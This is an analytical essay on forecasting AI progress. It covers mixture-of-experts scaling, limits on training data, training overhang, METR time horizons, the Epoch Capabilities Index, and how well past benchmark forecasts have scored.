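Developers also adopted mixture-of-experts designs, in which many layers contain hundreds of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses about 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters are used for each token. K3 therefore has 40 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but needs only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. The unused experts store knowledge that is needed for other tokens. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's score on factual questions follows its total parameter count more closely than its active parameter count.

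Serving such a model is still expensive because the chips must hold all of its parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, the memory of about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* puts K3's price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, much more than its predecessor's.

Developers moved compute into post-training, where it is used to run a model's attempts at problems and adds no parameters. Better methods also let them improve reasoning without making models larger. Li found that among open models of the same size, scores on the GPQA science questions rose by about two points a month, while factual recall did not improve. A customer who wants code or mathematics may gain little from a bigger model, and a model with a search engine can look up facts.

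Omdia attributes much of the stall to agents, which use tools running on cheap, ordinary processors instead of doing everything inside the model. Agents may help explain the stall in recent years, but Omdia dates its start to 2021, well before agents were in wide use.

### When public text runs out

Training sets for leading language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI puts the stock of public human text between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the time until one model uses the whole stock is

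years = ln(stock ÷ 15 trillion) ÷ ln 2.7

which gives 1.9 years for the low figure and 4.2 for the high one. The crossing therefore falls between 2026 and 2028.

Estimates of how much text the web holds vary widely because nobody has measured it directly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) starts from roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and four bytes a token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It then makes two adjustments that nearly cancel out. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much data. The result is an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, which the largest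 training sets would reach in 2028.

Disclosed training sets followed this trend for at least a year. Meta used 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, which is 2.7 times Llama 3's total, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3. The trend implies about 200 trillion at the end of 2026, but this can't be checked against K3, the largest open model, because Moonshot did not disclose its figure.

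Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers who train small models on extra text, at five times the recommended ratio of text to model size, would exhaust the stock of text a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fivefold trend puts the largest run at almost exactly that size now. If a shortage of text alone could stop progress in pretraining, the effect should already be visible. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, although OpenAI measures it on code, where a shortage of ordinary prose might not show.

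### Images, generated text and checkable problems

Developers can also train on other kinds of data, such as images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to text makes the stock about four times as large, enough for another year and a half of growth at 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks such data might multiply the stock by ten or more, and a tenfold increase would last 2.3 years. Neither estimate measures how much a model learns about reasoning or writing from a video. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that models still did worse on simple questions about pictures than on harder questions about text.

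Private messages and social media might delay the shortage by another year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Models can also write training text. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing tens of trillions of tokens a year. When successive models are trained on model output, they can lose the rarer parts of human writing and produce text that is more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text and discarding bad output both reduce the problem.

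Problems with checkable answers provide that filter. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, tests mark each attempt, so people need to supply only the problem and the test. DeepSeek generated around 100,000 tokens for each human-made token when it trained R1 this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games similarly, by playing against itself. This approach uses more compute for each token, because failed attempts and test runs also use compute. It works best in mathematics, software and games. For an essay or a legal argument, a developer has to use another model as the judge, which is less reliable than a test.

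### The data wall for mixture-of-experts models

Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that the shortage of text is much worse than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute to reach a given loss, but they need more text to make the best use of that compute. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is active. Nesov applies these multipliers to 40, the best ratio Meta measured for its largest Llama 3 model.

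| Training run | Share of parameters active | Tokens per active parameter | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | 1 in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion tokens |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | 1 in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (2028–2029) | 1 in 32 | 240 | 1,400 trillion tokens |

Repeating the training data covers part of the gap. In experiments from 2023, training on the same text five times worked almost as well as training on five times as much text, and there was still some benefit up to about 15 repetitions. Llama 4's 40 trillion tokens, used five times, would be worth about 200 trillion. To reach 1,400 trillion, a developer would have to train on 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov doubts would work well.

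Readers of the essay disagreed about whether these experiments, which used less than a trillion tokens, apply to today's training sets. One suspected that sets 40 times larger already repeat the same ideas in thousands of different wordings. Another replied that many things appear once in a hundred billion tokens, so more text keeps teaching a model about them. Li found that larger models keep answering more questions about obscure people and places, which fits the second view.

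The table assumes that developers build the model with the lowest loss for their available compute, but the sizes above suggest that they don't. The second row implies a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters and 53 trillion in total, more than ten times any estimate for GPT-5.5 except the top of Li's range and his withdrawn figure. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used for Grok 4. A lab with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP must therefore either build a much larger model or use most of the compute for something other than training on human text. The wall that Nesov describes is real for pretraining, but developers reach it by choosing to use all their compute for pretraining.

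### What reasoning training can add

That compute could instead go to reinforcement learning, whose value depends on whether it teaches a model new skills or mostly makes existing ones reliable. Nesov's evidence for the second view included the test in which the original model overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts at each problem. The researchers varied the training method and ran it for between 150 and 450 steps, but the number of attempts needed hardly changed, and it fell slightly with longer training. One would expect this if training made a model's best ideas more likely and its unusual ones rarer.

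Reinforcement learning also appears to give poor returns to scale. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3 show scores on a competition mathematics exam rising from about 26% to 88% as compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. Another 10,000-fold increase isn't possible before 2030, because compute for reinforcement learning can grow this fast only until it catches up with compute for pretraining.

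Evidence from 2026 indicates that reasoning can help a model recall facts it partly remembers but can't supply facts it never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score on factual questions by 2.3 points, helped most with moderately obscure facts, and didn't help with the most obscure ones.

For skills that a program can check, the limit looks much weaker than it did in 2025. AI systems proved new theorems in 2026, and the original training text contained no correct answers for them to recover. Better pretrained models contributed to these results, but a few hundred attempts by a 2025 base model were clearly a poor predictor of how far the whole method could go. However, developers who want models to know more still have a reason to make them larger.

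### The effect on training overhang

Steinhardt assumed in his estimate of 1.8 million human-years that scarce data would limit the overhang. His pessimistic bound relied on an earlier version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues, which treated books, Wikipedia and scientific papers as a separate stock. The updated paper cites evidence that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, so the bound now has little support.

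Steinhardt also thought that developers who ran short of text might build larger models, which would take more compute to run and so reduce the overhang. Developers have mostly kept the active part of each model small instead, and used the extra compute to generate data. Both choices raise the overhang, which counts all the training compute, including what is used to generate data. The table shows how many human-years of text the training compute could produce, at Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute.

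| Active parameters | Trained with 10²⁸ FLOP | Trained with 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trillion (Steinhardt's model) | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| 1 trillion | 19 million | 190 million |
| 100 billion (about the same as Kimi K3) | 190 million | 1.9 billion |

The bottom row is an extreme case, since a lab with 10²⁹ FLOP would probably build a model larger than K3. The middle row is more plausible and is 10 to 100 times Steinhardt's estimate.

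These figures are in years of text, and reasoning models use much more text for each piece of work than the models of 2023 did. If a model needs ten tokens of working for each token of human thought it replaces, 19 million years becomes 1.9 million, which is close to Steinhardt's number but for quite different reasons. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the same adjustment still leaves 19 million years.

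## Do benchmark trends show what models can do?

Training overhang is measured in years of text. To convert that into years of work, a forecaster has to know what models can do with the text. Most forecasters rely on two curves for this, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's curve is better known. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The group has since come to prefer uplift.

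### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest under 30 hours. To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If there are no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the time.

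A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Longer tasks fail more often, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. Such a model succeeds on about 82% of one-hour tasks and a third of 40-hour tasks.

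A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average, and the odds vary among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so someone who already knew the project would be faster.

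### A hidden score behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index deals with a different difficulty, which is that no single test suits both old and new models. It assumes that each model has a hidden capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts scores with

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores one half. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The units are a convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

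| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 169 |

The last horizon comes from a new set of tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

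Earlier estimates of the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for models released since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for those since 2023 (7-fold) and 89 days for those since 2024 (17-fold).

The index has risen linearly rather than exponentially. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024, and 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. In November 2026 it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini, the first model in the series, would have reached about 167 by then, so the best model is about half a year ahead of that trend. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских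 задач* (2026).

Each five-point rise in the index has coincided with roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but the two curves are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on programming and other tasks that software can grade. Developers also train models hard on those tasks.

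### The break in 2024

Both curves steepened during 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend at one date, and found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and METR's horizon 40% faster that October. Its later analysis, which produced the rates of 6 and 14 points, separated the models by type instead. It suggests that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster climb.

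In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the break more carefully on four measures: the index, METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted competing curves to the early results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later ones. Then it added one more model to the early set and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep.

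A single straight line fitted the WeirdML trend best, with no break. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working that way. Epoch AI therefore suspects that the 2024 speed-up may be strongest on tasks where a program can check the answer. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

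### How much depends on a few tasks

METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why the interval is so wide. On an ordinary benchmark, the scores of strong models bunch together near the maximum. When a model solves nearly all of METR's longest tasks, the results put a lower limit on its time horizon but don't show how much higher it could be. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an early estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on the old task suite as unreliable.

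The middle of the scale also had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models made all their progress on the chart in 2025. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them.

A researcher at METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under different assumptions, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

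| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
| Use other reasonable curve shapes | Down by as much as a third |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range from 0% to 60% |

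Counterintuitively, giving the model extra successes on easy tasks lowers its 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

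The result for private tasks comes almost entirely from a few research-engineering problems whose descriptions are public. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model seems unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind.

Errors in the task lengths bias the estimates in the same direction. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest listed lengths are likely to be overestimates, and they have the most influence on the results for the strongest models. METR concluded that nearly all these adjustments leave the estimate inside the published interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than any of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)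 also declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally, although she works at METR and the estimate had already made her January forecast look too low.

The later reading gives some support to a lower figure for Opus 4.6's horizon. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 14 points and the horizon doubled 1.7 times, or about eight points per doubling. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7.2 hours, the horizon doubled 2.5 times and the index rose 5.7 points per doubling, closer to the usual five.

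### From 12 hours to 2030

The doubling time matters more for 2030 than the interval does. Over the 47 months from February 2026 to January 2030, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 105-fold, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows about 11,000-fold.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 530 hours | 55,000 hours |
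| 12 hours | 1,300 hours | 130,000 hours |
| 66 hours | 6,900 hours | 730,000 hours |

A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, so the middle row runs from eight months of work to 66 years. The range is narrower but still wide if we start from the newer reading of 40 hours in September 2026. A seven-month doubling time then gives about 2,100 hours by January 2030, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 88,000.

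METR could not measure task lengths as large as the last one. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many good programmers would take on such a job. At the same rate, timing a 130,000-hour task would cost $6.5 million and take longer than a career. METR also counts only work that people can't split into independent pieces, so it could not substitute a thousand shorter tasks. The best reading of the upper forecasts is that task length would no longer limit a model.

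### Straight line, broken line or S-curve

Whether the fast rate lasts depends on the shape of the curve. METR compared three shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. In Epoch AI's test a year later, a line with a break in it did best, but several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well. Epoch AI concluded it could not determine a precise growth rate.

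These tests are of limited use for a forecast of 2030 because Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. A curve that does best over six months can still be badly wrong over three or four years. For example, a hyperbola and a straight line may differ by only a point or two on the index next spring, but the hyperbola may rise to infinity before 2030.

S-curves are even harder to rule out. Suppose the horizon can never pass some ceiling K. If an exponential trend would predict a horizon of E, the matching S-curve predicts

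E / (1 + E/K)

If growth followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the curve would be only 4% below an exponential that had reached 40 hours, a gap far too small for METR to detect. By January 2030, the ceiling would cut the slow trend's forecast from 2,100 hours to about 680 and the fast trend's from 88,000 to about 990, so the doubling time would matter much less. But the data don't show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves because, while growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

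The data alone can't determine which trend to extrapolate. If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth that began in 2024, that growth should slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. The seven-month doubling time might then return, which would put the forecast near 2,100 hours. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, the trend should bend upwards instead. Results from models released in 2027 will distinguish these explanations much better than refitting the old data.

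### Whether the axes mean anything

All of this assumes that hours and index points are sensible things to plot. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks and technical paper, but think the graph's vertical axis makes little sense.

Marcus and Davis argue that the time a task takes a person depends on many things that don't affect how hard it is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage takes a person longer when the passage is longer, yet ordinary software has done it almost flawlessly for decades. According to the chart, GPT-4 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people four minutes. Marcus and Davis think a tester could assemble one reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. That is a 40-fold difference,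 or three years of progress at a seven-month doubling time. A single number also can't be used to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah".

METR accepts much of this. It warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. It found similar exponential growth across fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons over all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. It argues that the trend is informative even if the level is not. If every task length in the suite were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

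That defence holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. The doubling time was more stable than the individual horizons, since its new value lies inside the old uncertainty interval. But extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon to January 2030 with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 makes the forecast nearly five times as high.

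Like ordinary benchmark scores, the index has no natural units. Nobody has shown that a model improves as much between 130 and 140 on the index as between 160 and 170. The steps are equal because Epoch AI assumes an S-curve of the same form for every benchmark, and another form could fit the scores about as well with different spacing. Time horizons have the same problem. The increase from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at 12, was larger in hours than all earlier AI progress combined, but it was one and a quarter doublings. The data do not show which measure is better, so the same progress can be described as exponential or steady.

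Benchmark designers also write their tests with current models in mind. If benchmarks released after 2024 favored skills that reasoning models had just gained, both curves could steepen without a matching change in general ability.

Epoch AI has partly addressed this. It prepared its data in four different ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and found the break each time. It also limits its claim to programming and mathematics. The index still has no natural unit, but it can rank models, since a model that scores well above another on many tests is very probably better at that kind of work. Forecasts of particular achievements, such as a program that passes its tests or a theorem that a computer can check, are also still possible because they need no scale.

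### What happens inside the companies

AI companies have begun to report how often their models succeed on ordinary work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses those reports to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are much longer, at about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times Naam's figures.

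Part of that gap exists because METR uses newcomers as its yardstick. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is a factor of 3 to 4, which is about two doublings, or seven months at the current pace.

Data from OpenAI help explain the slow growth that Naam found at 80% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. METR's curve can be fitted to these four figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

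| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimates are crude, because each curve passes through only two points and the values for 80% success lie well below the shortest range. Still, they suggest that Naam and METR disagree less than they seem to. At 50% success, the length of real tasks that models can complete has been doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the earlier estimate of seven. Multiplying 2.2 hours by ten to account for an expert's head start gives 22 hours, about half of METR's estimate of a working week. Reliability on short tasks has barely improved.

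The relevant row depends on who checks the work. A researcher who can test an answer in a minute gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. An agent that must complete ten steps unaided, with an 80% chance of success at each, finishes only about 11% of the time. Steinhardt's picture of models that work alone for days depends on models becoming more reliable at unaided work.

OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, and if they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the gains. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and grouped tasks by an estimate of human time. That makes its task lengths even less certain than METR's, which are based partly on measured times. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able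 to carry out tasks of a few days under human direction, but the September report shows that people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success depends at least as much on the type of work as on its length. By November, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Across broader categories, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

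METR has started to test models on tasks that a program can't grade. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its researchers judged that none of the results were useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. Each test has produced only one data point so far, so nobody can say how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

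### From more code to more software

Epoch AI tested models on realistic jobs in November 2026 and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch set for an employee, although the two in the title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The top ECI score therefore doesn't show that a company could hand a job over to the model.

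Studies of programmers show a similar gap between doing tasks and producing something. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes submitted per developer doubled, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them later. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the developers accomplished twice as much, since they could also have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

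Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At those rates, each doubling of coding activity brings about 20% more releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes, and test and ship the product, and faster coding does little to shorten those steps.

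A time horizon measures the part of the job that has sped up most. If the horizon doubles three times in a year, a forecaster can't conclude that companies will release eight times as much software, or even twice as much. Downloads also did not rise to match the extra code, so users had not yet gained much from it, though people often take time to adopt new programs.

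## How the forecasts have scored so far

Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to useful work, but they make forecasts easy to check, because the best score on a given date can be compared with the predicted one. Steinhardt began checking forecasts this way in 2021, two years before he described GPT2030.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a site that pays professionals for accurate probabilities, and competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. They had to give ranges as well as central guesses.

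Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of their forecasts. Models also improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than forecast at classifying images altered to fool them.

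The forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. One person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The size of the miss depends on the scale and the date. The score rose 7.5 times as much as forecast in percentage points, but 3.9 times as much on the logit scale. Google's Minerva model set the record with a score that came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

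Part of the error could have come from the website, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought a wider range might have fixed the MMLU forecast but almost certainly not his own MATH forecast. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast MATH for 2026 with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

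The second round of forecasts went better. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin.

A separate tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that the top score on MATH would pass 55% by 2024, which it did a year early. The experts did better, perhaps only because they had noticed Minerva in time. The year before, Steinhardt had the impression that experts were worse than the forecasters, but he suspects he was comparing formal forecasts with things experts said in hallways.

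### The forecasts for 2030

The table scores Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts, the Metaculus medians he cited, and Epoch AI's projections of 2025.

| Forecast | Made | Date or value predicted | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (Metaculus) | 2023 | 92% by 2025 | Met, about on time |
| 80% on the APPS programming problems (Metaculus) | 2023 | 2027 | Unmeasured, because developers now report newer tests |
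| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Metaculus) | 2023 | 2028 | Early: 2025 |
| Better than most mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | 2023 | 2030 | Early, judging by the open problems AI has solved |
| Superhuman hacking | 2023 | 2030 | Early on some tasks |
| Five times human speed | 2023 | 2030 | Early for raw text |
| Several days of work without help | 2023 | 2030 | Met on some tasks, open in general |
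| People still direct machine-learning research | 2023 | 2030 | Holds so far |
| A general-purpose model assembles a scale Ferrari | 2023 | 40% chance by 2030 | Open |
| FrontierMath solved (Epoch AI) | 2025 | As early as 2027 | Early: about 94% by September 2026 |
| AI proves substantive results on its own (Epoch AI) | 2025 | Plausible before 2030 | Early: 2026 |
| RE-Bench solved (Epoch AI) | 2025 | 2027 | Open, though past the human-expert level by the end of 2025 |

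Steinhardt was describing a model of 2030, so an ability he described can arrive in 2026 without contradicting him, though the models of 2030 will then probably be well beyond his description. Only the Metaculus medians can be early or late, because they predict dates.

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI's o3 saturated the available mathematics benchmarks in December 2024. For the MATH benchmark, Metaculus did not count answers that a model reached by running code, which can try a thousand numbers until one fits. This rule excluded the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored with a code tool in August 2023.

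The speed forecast came true early if you count only tokens. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second, which is 12 to 18 times Steinhardt's figure of 500 tokens a minute for humans. At those speeds, a reasoning model that writes ten tokens of working for each one the user sees would produce visible text at only 1.1 to 1.6 times the human rate.

He also argued that a developer could pay twice as much per token to run a model four times as fast. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship has a fast mode that runs at twice the speed for twice the price. That is half the speed his rule implies for that price, although OpenAI's prices need not follow its costs.

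Steinhardt expected a model of 2030 to get through several days' worth of human work before it needed steering. Models have already done this on some tasks, but in most jobs they still need steering much sooner. In June 2026 Claude Fable finished the game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, equivalent to six working days, though a game gives constant feedback. The systems that solved a famous problem in mathematics that autumn did about a thousand years' worth of thinking, by 80,000 Hours' estimate. On METR's software tasks, however, the best models could manage only about three hours at 80% reliability in September. OpenAI's staff had to step in on over half of the longer research tasks that succeeded.

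AI models are further along in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It is also OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. Robots have improved less, and nobody has shown a general-purpose model assembling the Ferrari.

Steinhardt forecast that in 2030 people would still choose the experiments and judge the results in machine-learning research, and so far they do. If AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project says it probably will, the forecast will fail three years early.

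### Mathematics ran ahead of nearly everyone

Epoch AI's FrontierMath projection is the easiest of its forecasts to score. The best result rose from 2% in late 2024 to 24% after OpenAI showed o3 that December, and to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026) reports 94% by September 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and the last problem that no model had solved was solved too (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI's 2025 report had quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that, short of a real expert, the only way to solve the benchmark's hardest problems in the near term would be a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. As late as October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of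 FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put about 20% of the problems out of reach of the models of the time. That estimate was probably right for those models, but it was out of date in less than a year.

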